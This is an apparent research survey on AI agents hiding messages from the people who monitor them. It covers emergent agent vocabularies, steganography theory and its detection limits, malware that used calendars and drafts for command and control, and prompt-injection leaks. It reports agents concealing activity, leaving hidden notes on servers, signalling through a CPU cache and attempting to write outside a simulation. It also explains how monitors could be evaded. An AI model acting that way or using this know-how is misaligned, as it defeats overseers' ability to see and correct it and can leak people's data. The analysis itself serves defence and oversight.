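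The headlines often went further. The full title of *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) includes the phrase "para dejar fuera a los humanos", or "to keep humans out". Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how groups settle on shared words, rejects this reading in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026). He points out that Emergence neither told the agents to invent expressions nor rewarded them for it. In his view, the experiment has not shown that they hid their conversations deliberately. Emergence also ran each town only once, so it is unclear how regularly the slang would return.

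Emergence's researchers also reported, however, that agents tried to conceal their activities after the researchers introduced disruptions such as phishing attacks and false information. This account comes from 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report. The item lists the concealment separately from the agents' language and does not say that they used the language to conceal anything. The same towns may well have contained both real concealment and innocent slang.

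### Whether unfamiliar language is evidence of hiding

Groups produce new words even when they have nothing to hide. Baronchelli describes a 2015 experiment in which he and Damon Centola paired people to name the same face and paid them when they chose the same name. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but in groups where everyone mixed, one name spread until everyone used it. Agents that meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate are in a similar position, and a short expression saves them from explaining the same thing again.

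Language can also become unreadable when nothing in training keeps it readable. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained two agents to negotiate without rewarding them for grammatical English. The agents' messages turned into repetitive strings that worked well in the negotiation. The researchers changed the training to keep the output closer to human language, as SmarterArticles recounts, but the press turned this into a story about a secret language and a panicked shutdown.

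*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) uses the heading "Language Encryption" for an episode on Moltbook, a public social network for agents. One agent published a manifesto complaining that English was wordy, ambiguous and inefficient for machines, and proposed a compact symbolic system instead. Other agents took it up at once. The heading suggests a secrecy that the episode does not show, since the proposal was public and its stated motive was efficiency. The system could still leave a human reader unable to follow later messages.

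*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026), a much larger study, tracked newly coined names through about 2.56 million messages in simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. Adoption rose with exposure and was highest near the agent that had coined the name. Most names that spread across a town within hours referred to tools and proposals, as expected from agents doing ordinary work. But agents in one town coined many new names in a short time after trying to write to places outside the simulation. New vocabulary may therefore accompany behavior that operators would want to know about, even when agents are not using it as a disguise.

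The mix of models also seems to affect how much slang agents use. Linguists who studied the Emergence conversations found less slang where agents ran on different models, according to *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026). Agents built on the same model may pick up each other's metaphors more easily because they share the same associations. If so, slang would be more common in a company that runs all its agents on one model, whether or not the agents were hiding anything.

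Unfamiliar language is therefore weak evidence of hiding. If none of the Emergence agents were hiding anything in their messages, a monitor that flagged every message a person could not follow would have had a false positive rate of about 55% among the Gemini agents and over 40% among the Claude agents. It would also have been poorly suited to detecting steganography, which is supposed to avoid attention by producing text that looks ordinary.

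Information that turns up where it could not have arrived openly would be better evidence. In the cover-letter experiment, the researchers knew exactly what information the first model was not allowed to pass on, so they could check whether it affected the second model's decisions. Agents' written reasoning may also help, as it did for METR, which found little in it to suggest that the OpenAI agents meant their odd shorthand to deceive people.

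Drift still weakens a monitor that depends on reading messages. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, said that observability is not the same as understandability. A company can store every message its agents send and still miss a plan because its reviewers skip the parts they cannot understand.

### Toy tasks and real work software

None of the experiments that measured hidden messages took place in a working office. Motwani and colleagues used staged conversations, including the one with the investment adviser. The cover-letter study used a simplified hiring process. Tailor and colleagues passed single texts from a sender to a receiver, and Buscemi and colleagues used games. The Emergence agents had more than 120 tools, including web browsing, and received live news and weather, but their towns were simulated and the experiment was not designed to measure steganography.

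Other projects have given agents real accounts. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes six agents that spent two weeks on a live server of the chat service Discord, with email, persistent files and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers made ordinary requests or looked for weaknesses, and recorded ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. In the AI Village, agents work towards shared goals using group chat, email and Google Docs. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich) reports that the Village has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. These settings look much more like work in ordinary software-as-a-service tools, but neither project set out to test whether agents hide messages from a reader.

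The gap makes the laboratory success rates hard to apply to an office, where the true rates could be higher or lower. Office agents would have to want to hide something, agree on a scheme and know who was reading. A test that supplies the message, the rule and a waiting receiver removes most of these difficulties. But office agents may work together for weeks, while most of the tests gave a model a single attempt. The tests also used older or smaller models than the best ones now available.

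The OpenAI incident comes closest to evidence from real software. Its agents had strong reasons to coordinate and plenty of time, and they wrote to each other openly. But no person was reading the board for most of that time, so the agents had no need to disguise anything, and the incident may be weak evidence of what they could have hidden. To find out what agents do when someone is reading, researchers would have to give one agent in a real workspace information it must not share, monitor the shared records, and check whether another agent acts on that information.

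## When a hidden message cannot be detected

An experiment can show that a model hid a message from one monitor, but not whether a better monitor would have found it. Theory can sometimes answer that question. For some hidden messages, researchers have proved that no monitor reading the records could do better than guessing. For others, they have worked out how much evidence a monitor would need to detect them. Much of this work predates AI agents by decades, and it relies on assumptions that office records only partly meet.

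### Lampson's confinement problem

In the early 1970s, programs belonging to different people often shared one computer. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He noted that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers has those answers as evidence.

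Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can write data to storage that its owner later reads. It can hide data in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It can also use something that nobody meant to carry information, such as how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for this third kind. OpenAI's agents used storage when they left notes on the package server. An agent hiding a message in the wording of a ticket would be using a legitimate output, and one hiding it in the timing of its edits would be using a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

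Lampson thought storage was fairly straightforward to police once the designer had identified every kind of storage in the system. Identifying every kind can be hard, as OpenAI found when agents returned to its rebuilt server and left messages in folder names instead of files. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

A program that calls no other program cannot leak information, but Lampson considered banning such calls "quite impractical", and an agent under that ban could do no office work. He proposed masking instead, in which the customer decides what goes into each remaining channel. For example, the customer might calculate the bill from a published price list, and the program's owner could accept or refuse it. A company could mask some of an agent's choices in the same way, by letting the calendar pick the meeting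 time or limiting a ticket field to a short menu. It could hardly mask the description of a software fault, because it wants the agent to choose the words.

### Simmons's prisoners and their warden

Ten years later, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed a similar problem as a story. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden's staff carry their letters, and the warden reads every one and delivers only those that look harmless. He allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners therefore need to hide their plan in innocent text and recognise each other's genuine letters.

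Lampson's customer could redesign the system, but the warden can only read, change, forge or withhold letters. A company that rents both its agents and its office software is in a position closer to the warden's. Researchers call a warden passive if he only reads the letters and active if he interferes with them. Motwani and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents. Their active monitors can insert messages into the channels between agents, and the most powerful can also modify the agents' internal states.

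### Cachin's measure

Simmons's story does not say how to measure how suspicious a letter looks. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a measure that compares two probability distributions, P for innocent content and Q for content with a hidden message. It is the relative entropy between them, in bits:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the chance that innocent content takes the form x, and q(x) is the chance that content with a hidden message does. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

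Suppose an agent's ticket comments are either long or short. Half are long when the agent is innocent, and 68% are long when it is hiding messages in them. If the monitor can see only the length, the relative entropy is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.68) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.32), or about 0.1 bits per comment.

This number limits any monitor. However a monitor works, it ends by sorting records into suspicious and innocent, and sorting cannot create a difference that was not there before. If α is the false positive rate and β is the share of hidden messages that the monitor misses, then:

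α log₂(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log₂((1−α)/β) ≤ D(P‖Q)

If a monitor never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the left side becomes log₂(1/β), so β, the share of messages it misses, must be at least 2^(−D). When D is 0.1 bits per record, a monitor that judges one record at a time misses at least 93% of the records that contain messages. Letting it wrongly flag 1% of innocent records lowers that minimum only to 90%.

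### Why more records help the monitor

If records are independent, their relative entropies add up. Fifty records at 0.1 bits each give 5 bits, which lowers the minimum miss rate for a monitor with no false alarms from 93% for one record to 2^(−5), or about 3%. Similarly, a slightly unfair coin becomes easy to identify only after many tosses.

The 3% is a lower bound, and a real monitor may do much worse. In the ticket example, a monitor that never raised a false alarm would miss every agent hiding messages, because an innocent agent could by chance write 50 long comments out of 50. A more practical monitor might flag any agent with at least 32 long comments. It would wrongly flag about 3% of innocent agents and catch about 78% of agents hiding messages. With 200 comments and a threshold of 118, both error rates would fall below 1%.

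Office records are rarely independent, though. A weekly meeting produces 50 nearly identical calendar entries a year, and the last 49 add little evidence. Detection also depends on knowing which records came from the same agent. Suppose ten agents sign in through one service account and only one of them hides messages. The share of long comments under that account rises from 50% to just 51.8%, and the relative entropy falls to about 0.001 bits per comment. The monitor would need more than 5,000 comments to collect the 5 bits that 50 comments from that one agent would have supplied. Giving each agent its own identity therefore makes hidden messages easier to detect, in addition to the usual benefit of knowing whom to hold responsible.

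### What perfect security proves

Steganography is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if content with a hidden message has exactly the same distribution as innocent content. The relative entropy between the two is then zero, so by the inequality the monitor must flag records with a message exactly as often as innocent ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. More computing power does not help, and neither do more records, because the total relative entropy is still zero.

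A weaker standard allows small differences as long as no monitor with realistic computing power could find them. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that sufficiently capable agents could meet this standard against a passive monitor if they shared suitable resources for coordinating.

Both standards cover only what the monitor observes. A proof that a message is undetectable in ticket text does not apply to a monitor that also reads the agent's chain of thought or measures its activations. These extra observations can raise the relative entropy but never lower it. The proof also does not cover what the receiving agent does with the message.

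To communicate with a guarantee that the hidden message cannot be detected, the sender needs an exact model of innocent content and a secret shared with the receiver, and the message has to arrive unaltered. Altering the record doesn't make it look more suspicious, but it may prevent the receiver from reading the message.

According to Motwani and colleagues, two agents would have to share several things for perfect security. These are the rules for writing and reading messages, the setting for how randomly the model picks its words, and a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. The models tested in 2024 had only limited ability to do this.

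### The assumptions in calendars, tickets and commits

Innocent calendar content is hard to model exactly. Holidays, deadlines and personal habits all affect when people meet, and an agent cannot know the precise chance that a sales team would choose three o'clock on a Thursday. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) states more generally that neither the hider nor the detector knows the source of the cover perfectly, and concludes that perfectly secure systems for complex covers such as digital media will probably never exist.

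Text written by a language model may be an exception. If a company's agents write its ticket comments, innocent content is whatever the model would have written without a hidden message, and the model determines how probable each text is. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a generative model's output can hide information undetectably in this sense. The assumption is therefore most plausible for the free text in tickets and commit messages.

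The sender of a hidden message has to get the facts right as well as the style. A monitor can check whether the fault reported in a ticket exists and whether a commit message matches the code. Code also has to run and pass its tests, which rules out many possible commits.

The monitor also needs a model of innocent content, which may be less accurate than the sender's. If the monitor learned what is normal from last year's tickets, a new project or an updated agent could look like steganography. An imperfectly hidden message can go unnoticed for a long time because the monitor cannot distinguish the small traces it leaves from ordinary changes in content.

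Two copies of one model have the same training, but it can't serve as their shared secret if a monitor runs a third copy. The secret has to come from somewhere else, such as a prompt, a file or an earlier exchange. An agent that starts each session without a memory must keep the secret outside the model, usually somewhere the operator can read. Calendars, ticket systems and repositories also store old records, so investigators who found the secret a year later might be able to read the old messages, provided that nobody had deleted the originals.

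According to Schroeder de Witt, however, agents can do without a secret key if the channel has enough entropy, meaning enough unpredictable choice. A calendar entry with a time and a four-word title has little entropy. A long ticket or a large commit has far more, so a company cannot count on the lack of a key to protect it there. The agents would still have to settle on the same scheme, which agents working independently seldom managed in tests.

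Whether a hidden message stays unaltered depends on the tool and the team's habits. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, so changing a stored commit changes its hash. But many teams combine several commits into one before merging them, or run a program that reformats the code, and either can alter the message. People also move meetings and reword tickets, though an agent would still get the message if it read the original first or could open the ticket's history.

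Deliberately altering content can disrupt a hidden message with fewer errors than a sender might expect. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) studied a warden who adds errors to a channel whose users share no secret key. They found that the number of errors needed to disrupt the channel grows at most in proportion to the square root of the cover's length. If 100 errors are enough for a cover with 10,000 elements, about 1,000 should be enough for one with a million, which is 0.1% of the elements instead of 1%. Spreading an unkeyed message over more content therefore makes it more vulnerable to a given rate of errors. The result does not apply to agents that share a key, and a company that rewrites its agents' text risks damaging their work, to a degree that depends on the rewriting method.

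### The square-root law

A sender without an exact model of innocent content leaves some trace, and must hide less to make that trace smaller. Suppose the agent in the earlier example puts messages in only half of its ticket comments. The share of long comments falls from 68% to 59%, halfway back to normal, but the relative entropy falls to about 0.024 bits per comment, roughly a quarter of what it was. The monitor now needs about four times as many comments to gather the same evidence, but the agent sends only about twice as much hidden content in those comments because it uses half as many of them for messages.

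Under the square-root law, the amount a sender can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows with the square root of the amount of cover. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example in which four times as much cover holds twice as much hidden message. An agent could hide ten times as much in 10,000 tickets as in 100, but only a tenth as much per ticket.

The square root law began with results on how much a sender can hide across many files. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* adapted these results to a single file and tested three real hiding methods. The 2009 paper on Markov covers then gave a formal proof under two conditions. The first is that the cover follows a stationary Markov chain, in which each element depends only on the one before it and the probabilities never change. The second is that the sender's alterations are independent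 of one another. An office calendar fits the first condition poorly because its patterns change with every new project.

Researchers disagree about how far the law extends. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* presents it as valid for every hiding method. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it with "a pinch of salt", because the proofs rely on fairly restrictive assumptions and other models give different results. In some of these models, the amount that can be hidden grows as √n log n, where n is the number of channel uses, and in others it grows in proportion to n. The paper attributes the larger departure from the law to a disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

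The more cautious view seems right for AI agents. Theory predicts growth in direct proportion for a perfectly secure system, and an agent hiding messages in its own free text could come close to one. An agent that books meetings among people whose habits it only partly knows is more likely to face the square-root limit. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) distinguishes the law's use as a rule of thumb from its other meanings and describes the rule of thumb as robust for imperfect systems.

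Even as a rule of thumb, the law gives only proportions, so a company cannot use it to calculate how many bits an agent could safely hide in its first 100 tickets. That number depends on a constant that varies with the cover and the method. The law is still a reason to keep records longer, because a sender that maintains a constant rate becomes easier to detect as records accumulate.

### Limiting a channel that nobody can close

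Lampson's masking can be inefficient to enforce, since it may mean slowing a program down or generating false activity to cover its real activity. If the customer can accept some leakage, he wrote, it is more efficient to limit how much the channel can carry. A restricted format for bills might reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. Noise does not prevent leaks either, because as long as a program affects the system's performance at all, suitable coding can get information through reliably, although perhaps very slowly.

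The US Department of Defense turned this compromise into a procedure. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, required developers of higher-security systems to search for covert channels and to measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. It treated 100 bits per second as a high rate and anything below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Systems were also supposed to be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that could exceed one bit every ten seconds.

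These limits made most sense for protecting large files. A channel that carries one bit per second can leak 86,400 bits a day, or about 10,800 characters of plain text, which is very little compared with a database. But a short secret, such as a 128-bit encryption key, would leak in just over two minutes.

A company could make the same kind of estimate for its agents. If an agent may choose among 16 equally suitable times for a meeting, the choice can carry at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so twenty meetings a week could carry 80 bits. If the calendar software offered only two times for each meeting, the weekly limit would be 20 bits, and if the software set the time itself, the times would carry nothing from the agent. Free text is much harder to limit. Even at one bit per word, a 200-word ticket comment could carry 200 bits, more than all of the week's meeting times.

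Such estimates also leave out any channel that nobody has thought of. In OpenAI's October 2026 security tests, agents on separate virtual machines signalled to each other through shared hardware after testers asked them to find a way to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

### When one bit is enough

Schroeder de Witt's more basic objection to capacity limits is that they limit information, not harm. An ordinary program that leaks part of a customer file does not select the damaging part. An agent that understands the file can send the fact that matters most, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If the receiving agent can work out which question the signal answers, the sender needs to transmit only the answer, which may take a single bit.

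According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity therefore protects against serious harm only if the sender does not reason strategically, the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or the channel's remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of that fact. The last condition is easy to meet when the harm depends on thousands of records, but very hard when it depends on one answer. If outsiders believe there is a 5% chance that a company is about to be sold, the answer contains only about 0.29 bits of information. The company would have to keep the channel's total capacity, not its capacity per second, below that amount.

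The note makes a theoretical argument about the worst case and reports no experiments. Its one-bit example requires two agents to pick the same question and the same meaning for the signal without discussing either. Copies of GPT-4 often failed to agree on even a simple hiding scheme when they could not communicate. Newer models may do better, and two agents working on the same loan application would probably find it obvious which question matters.

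Schroeder de Witt also expects progress in AI to help the agents more than their monitors. A better monitor can interpret messages and find channels more reliably, but neither ability helps much if one unnoticed bit is enough to cause harm. An investigator also can't test for a channel by posing as one of the agents if the agents authenticate their messages, as Simmons's prisoners needed to. Some agents on OpenAI's July message board already signed their posts, though apparently not to keep investigators out.

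The note develops its alternatives less than its criticism. Schroeder de Witt suggests giving agents incentives not to cause harm and controlling what they know in common, but concedes that it is far from clear what tools could control this shared knowledge. Defenders could also look for the effects of a message instead of the message itself. A bank whose agents leaked news of a takeover might notice suspicious trades even if every calendar entry and ticket looked normal. Whether that would prevent any harm depends on how soon the trades became visible.

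## How malware that uses calendars, drafts and file stores was caught

Spies hide messages in work software to control malware, and they did so before AI agents had accounts there. Several security companies have published detailed reports on how they found the malware. In most of these cases, investigators noticed the break-in first and then discovered the calendar, spreadsheet or mail draft that carried the commands.

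### Why blocking an address fails

If malware fetches its instructions from a server the attacker rents, a security team that learns the server's address can block it across the whole company. Attackers avoid this with a tactic called living off the land. *Google Calendar as C2 Infrastructure* (Chen and Hsu, 2025) describes two versions of it (C2 is short for command and control). An attacker can misuse programs that come with the victim's operating system, or send commands through well-known outside services such as Google Drive. Chen and Hsu call the second version living off trusted sites.

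Attackers have controlled malware through outside services since at least 2009. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how attackers direct malware, lists a report from that year on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that took its commands from Twitter. Attackers began using business tools later. In late 2022, the research team at the security company Elastic first saw malware use Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, calendars and files in Microsoft 365.

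A company that runs on Microsoft 365 can hardly block Graph, because its ordinary office programs need the same address. Elastic Security Labs' *REF7707 summarized* urges defenders not to block it unless they understand what the business would lose. The traffic is also encrypted, so unless the company decrypts it, a network monitor can see that a computer contacted Microsoft, but not which mailbox it opened or what it wrote there.

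### TOUGHPROGRESS in Google Calendar

Google and the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 separately found the same malware in late 2024. In late October, Google's researchers discovered that attackers had broken into a government website and were using it to infect other government bodies, according to a passage from Google's report quoted in *China-linked APT41 used Google Calendar as C2 to control its TOUGHPROGRESS malware* (Paganini, 2025). At about the same time, TeamT5 received an incident report from a Taiwanese IT company where an intruder had taken over a web server and moved on to other machines. Google named the malware TOUGHPROGRESS, and TeamT5 named it Calendarwalk. The *TOUGHPROGRESS* entry in Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware, confirms that they are the same and dates Google's report to 28 May 2025. Both companies attribute the malware to APT41, a hacking group that works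 for the Chinese state.

The malware signed in to the attackers' Google calendar. It wrote details of the infected computer into the description of one event and watched for other events that contained commands. Chen and Hsu of TeamT5 found that events with reports from victims were always dated 30 May 2023 and events with commands were always dated 30 July 2023. The events the malware created lasted zero minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hacking Group APT41 Exploits Google Calendar to Target Governments*.

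This calendar would have looked strange to anyone who opened it, because it held zero-length meetings on two past dates, with unreadable descriptions. But the victims could not open it, and their own calendar logs would have contained no trace of it because the activity took place outside their accounts. TeamT5's researchers opened the calendar with credentials that the malware contained in plain text. They decrypted some of the events and found a command from the attacker and a report from a computer in an IT company's human resources system.

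Google was better placed because it ran the service. It wrote custom fingerprints, patterns that identify the attackers' calendars, and used them to find and take down those calendars. SecurityWeek reports that Google also disrupted the group's Workspace projects, warned the affected organisations and gave them samples of the malware's network traffic. Google said it had seen the group use free web hosting to spread TOUGHPROGRESS and other malware since August 2024, so TOUGHPROGRESS may have been in use for about two months before Google found the infected website. The takedown doesn't seem to have deterred the group for long. Cyber Security News' *China-Aligned TA415 Hackers Uses Google Sheets and Google Calendar for C2 Communications* reports that the group was using both services against American government, academic and think-tank targets in July and August 2025.

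### HOLLOWGRAPH and the meetings in 2050

A second calendar case became public in July 2026, when *Researchers Uncover HOLLOWGRAPH* (Joseph, 2026) reported on research by the security company Group-IB. The HOLLOWGRAPH malware used the calendar of a Microsoft 365 mailbox that attackers had taken over from an Israeli organisation. The attackers left instructions there as events, and the malware replied by creating events with encrypted stolen files attached. Because the mailbox's owner might look at the calendar, the attackers dated every event 13 May 2050.

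Group-IB lists the date among the signs that defenders should search for, but it doesn't say that the date led to the malware's discovery or explain how it got its first sample. Somebody in Israel had uploaded the malware's files, presumably to a service that scans suspicious programs, so the investigation may well have started from the program instead of the calendar.

An event's date is still a good clue for anyone who knows to check it. A person paging through the coming weeks won't see an event dated 24 years ahead, but it stands out in a list sorted by date because hardly anyone books a one-hour meeting that far in advance. A search for far-future events would have missed TOUGHPROGRESS, whose events were dated in the past. A search for events dated years before or after they were created would find both kinds, but it would also flag some anniversaries and imported old calendars.

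Group-IB found 12 infected systems, of which about three were actively communicating with the attackers. The traffic it saw dated from 3 June to 9 July 2026, so the malware ran for at least five weeks. Group-IB mentions no action by Microsoft in its report.

HOLLOWGRAPH could also be detected outside Microsoft 365. To keep its access to the mailbox, it fetched fresh credentials by looking up names under an internet domain that the attackers owned. A company that monitors such lookups could notice them without seeing the calendar. Group-IB recommends this monitoring, and an alert whenever somebody creates new credentials for an application.

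### Spreadsheets, drafts and chat channels

Security software first detected GRIDTIDE, malware that took its commands from a Google spreadsheet, through its activity on a Linux server, not its use of the spreadsheet. The software flagged an unfamiliar program that had opened a command line with full administrator rights and then checked which rights it had. Analysts at Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, judged this malicious, and their investigation led to the spreadsheet. By 18 February 2026 Google had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026).

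The attackers had not exploited a flaw in Google Sheets, so Google acted against their accounts instead of patching the product. It closed their cloud projects, cut off their access to the spreadsheets and notified the victims. Some of the group's servers and domains had been active since at least 2023, but that doesn't prove that GRIDTIDE is equally old.

According to Elastic Security Labs, the attackers behind FINALDRAFT put commands in a mailbox's drafts folder, and the malware read them, deleted them and left its answers as new drafts. Nobody sent these messages, so a filter on outgoing mail would have missed them. A cluster of alerts in late November 2024, from computers at a South American foreign ministry, exposed the malware. Among other steps, the attackers downloaded files with a Windows program meant for managing security certificates. The earliest known sample of their tools dates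 from May 2023, about 18 months before the alerts.

Elastic Security Labs found signs of further victims by registering a domain that appeared in an old sample and whose registration had lapsed. Computers on the networks of eight telecommunications and internet companies in Southeast Asia then tried to connect to it.

A group that the security company ESET (2026) named GopherWhisper used Slack, Discord and Outlook drafts. ESET discovered the group in January 2025 after finding a previously unknown malicious program on a government system in Mongolia. The group had created its Outlook account the previous July, so that part of the operation may have gone unnoticed for about six months. ESET used access tokens in the malware to retrieve thousands of the attackers' messages from Slack and Discord. Some were left over from tests that the attackers had run on their own machines. Most of the messages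 were sent between 8 am and 5 pm in China's time zone, which is one of ESET's reasons for linking the group to China.

None of these reports describes an analyst who spotted a strange calendar event, spreadsheet or draft and traced it back to the malware. One reason may be that the alerts in the FINALDRAFT and GRIDTIDE cases came from products that monitor computers, sold by Elastic and Google. The reports also cover only attacks that somebody caught, so an attack that left traces only in the cloud service may have gone unreported.

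For the same reason, it is hard to say how common this kind of abuse is. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it a common tactic but gives no rate. The number of victims in a single campaign is a minimum and can't be turned into a share of all intrusions. The nearest measurement covers how malware reaches victims rather than how it receives commands. *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025), a study of malware advertised in YouTube videos, found that criminals stored the malware on mainstream file-sharing sites in most cases, most often on MediaFire and less often on services such as Dropbox. A company that wants a base rate for its own alerts would have to estimate it from its own records.

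### What one detection rule needs to see

Security companies turn cases like these into rules that raise alerts automatically. Elastic's *Google Calendar C2 via Script Interpreter*, a rule for Macs, targets malicious software packages that read a calendar event to find the address of the attacker's real server, then connect to that server.

The rule runs every five minutes on records of network connections that Elastic's software collects on each computer. It matches when the same program makes two connections within 20 seconds, first to an address that Google uses for calendar links and then to a server for which the records contain no domain name. The program must either be one of three common script interpreters (programs that run code written in a language such as Python) or lack a trusted digital signature. Contacting Google Calendar is normal, and so is connecting to a server by its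 numerical address, but it is less usual for a script to do one right after the other. Elastic rates a match as high severity, with a risk score of 73.

The rule uses only connections, so it can't distinguish a calendar event that contains a hidden address from a staff meeting. Elastic warns that the rule may flag scheduling apps, calendar synchronisation tools, employees' own automation scripts and developers who are testing a calendar feature. For example, a script could match if it opens a shared calendar link and then saves the result to an office database that it reaches by numerical address. An analyst would have to find the script, ask its owner about it and check the account's calendar log.

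The rule would have missed both calendar cases above. TOUGHPROGRESS ran on Windows and received its commands in the calendar itself, so it didn't need a second server. HOLLOWGRAPH used a different company's calendar. Elastic's written guide describes the rule as identifying script interpreters that connect to Google Calendar's programming interface, but the query covers only the link address. A security team that read only the guide would overestimate its protection. Elastic states that it produced the guide with generative AI and then reviewed it, which may explain the mismatch.

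A broader detection rule catches more malware but creates more work. IMDA's *APT41 Recent Activities*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, recommends rules to detect suspicious use of the Google Calendar interface, for example by scripts. Elastic's *Connection to Commonly Abused Web Services* is much broader, covering more than 80 address patterns on Windows, including those of Microsoft Graph, Slack, Trello, Notion, GitHub and Google's programming interfaces. Elastic gives a match a risk score of only 21 and warns of "a high chance to produce false positives". To reduce these, the rule exempts programs installed in the usual folders and many programs with trusted signatures. It can therefore miss malware that runs inside a trusted program, as TOUGHPROGRESS did. The rule has reached version 128, which suggests how much upkeep it needs.

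Whether this rule flags an approved agent would depend on how the agent is run, regardless of whether it is coordinating covertly. If it runs inside an installed office program, the rule exempts it whatever it writes. If an employee starts it from a script in a personal folder, it could raise an alert every time it opens a ticket. Neither of Elastic's rules would catch an agent that runs on its provider's servers, because the agent's connections never pass through a computer that the employer monitors.

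Google Threat Intelligence Group published a search for GRIDTIDE that has the same problem. It looks for any program other than a web browser that uses certain Google Sheets functions. Suppose a company has one server infected with GRIDTIDE and 40 approved agents that use those functions to update spreadsheets. The search returns all 41. The company can easily find the infected server by putting the agents on a list of exceptions, but then the search will never flag anything the agents do.

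### Which clues would work for agents

Malware is a foreign program that has to break in and use an account the attacker has stolen or set up, whereas an agent is an approved program with its own account. Most of the signs that exposed the malware came from this difference. An agent doesn't arrive as an unknown file or need to renew stolen credentials through a suspicious domain. Two agents in the same company don't need to contact an outside server, since both can already open the same calendar. Group-IB's advice to watch for calendar changes made "by an application rather than a user" is sensible against HOLLOWGRAPH, but in a company with agents it would flag every booking they make.

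Signs of a break-in still help detect agents that break in somewhere, as OpenAI's did, but not agents that only exchange messages through records they are allowed to edit.

Records that make no sense for their purpose are a more durable clue, because they are odd whether malware or an agent wrote them. Examples are a one-hour meeting in 2050 and a folder whose name is a request for help. But the defender needs to know which odd records are approved. Claude agents writing a compiler claimed jobs with small text files, which could look just as strange to someone who didn't know about the project. This clue also won't reveal a message hidden in a sensible ticket comment.

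Agents might also check repeatedly for messages, as malware does. GRIDTIDE checked for a new command every second, then every five to ten minutes if none had arrived after two minutes. An agent waiting for another agent's note would also have to keep checking. But agents that take jobs from a shared task board have permission to check it repeatedly, so the checking is suspicious only if the agent's task gives it no reason to open that record. Detecting it also requires the service to log reads, and Google Calendar's log mainly records changes.

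Fingerprints would probably work less well against AI agents. Google could search for the attackers' calendars because every copy of TOUGHPROGRESS used the same format. A language model can word each message differently, so a fingerprint taken from one pair of agents might not match the next pair's messages.

A company has an advantage over the victims of TOUGHPROGRESS because it owns the accounts its agents use. Chen and Hsu, like ESET, could read the attackers' messages only because they found credentials in the malware. A company can open its agents' calendars, tickets and documents and read any messages that haven't been deleted. GRIDTIDE cleared its spreadsheet each time it started, and FINALDRAFT deleted commands after reading them, so it would help to keep copies that the agents can't delete.

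Owning the accounts also lets a company suspend an agent as soon as it finds a problem, without waiting for Google or Microsoft to act. Suspending the agent may not achieve much by itself. APT41 reportedly returned to Google Calendar within months of losing its calendars there, and OpenAI's agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt package server in less than three days. A replacement agent with the same task and permissions would have the same reasons to leave notes.

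## Agents tricked into leaking data through connected apps

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in something an agent reads. This works because a language model receives its user's request and everything it looks up as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in an email or ticket as if the user had typed it. The outsider needs no malware or company account, since anyone can send an email and many companies let the public file tickets.

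### What turns an agent into a leak

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Many office agents need all three. An agent that handles a sales team's mail, for example, looks up customer records, reads what strangers write and sends replies. A stranger could email the agent and ask it to include customers' records in its reply. If the agent obeys, it uses only abilities the company gave it on purpose.

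Taking away an agent's ability to read outside text, access private data, or send data out prevents this kind of leak, but it may also prevent the agent from doing its job. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because even a request to load something from an outside server can carry data. If agents read each other's tickets, a company has to consider their abilities together, since a stranger's text can pass from an agent that reads outside mail to one that has access to private data.

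### Leaks that vendors have repaired

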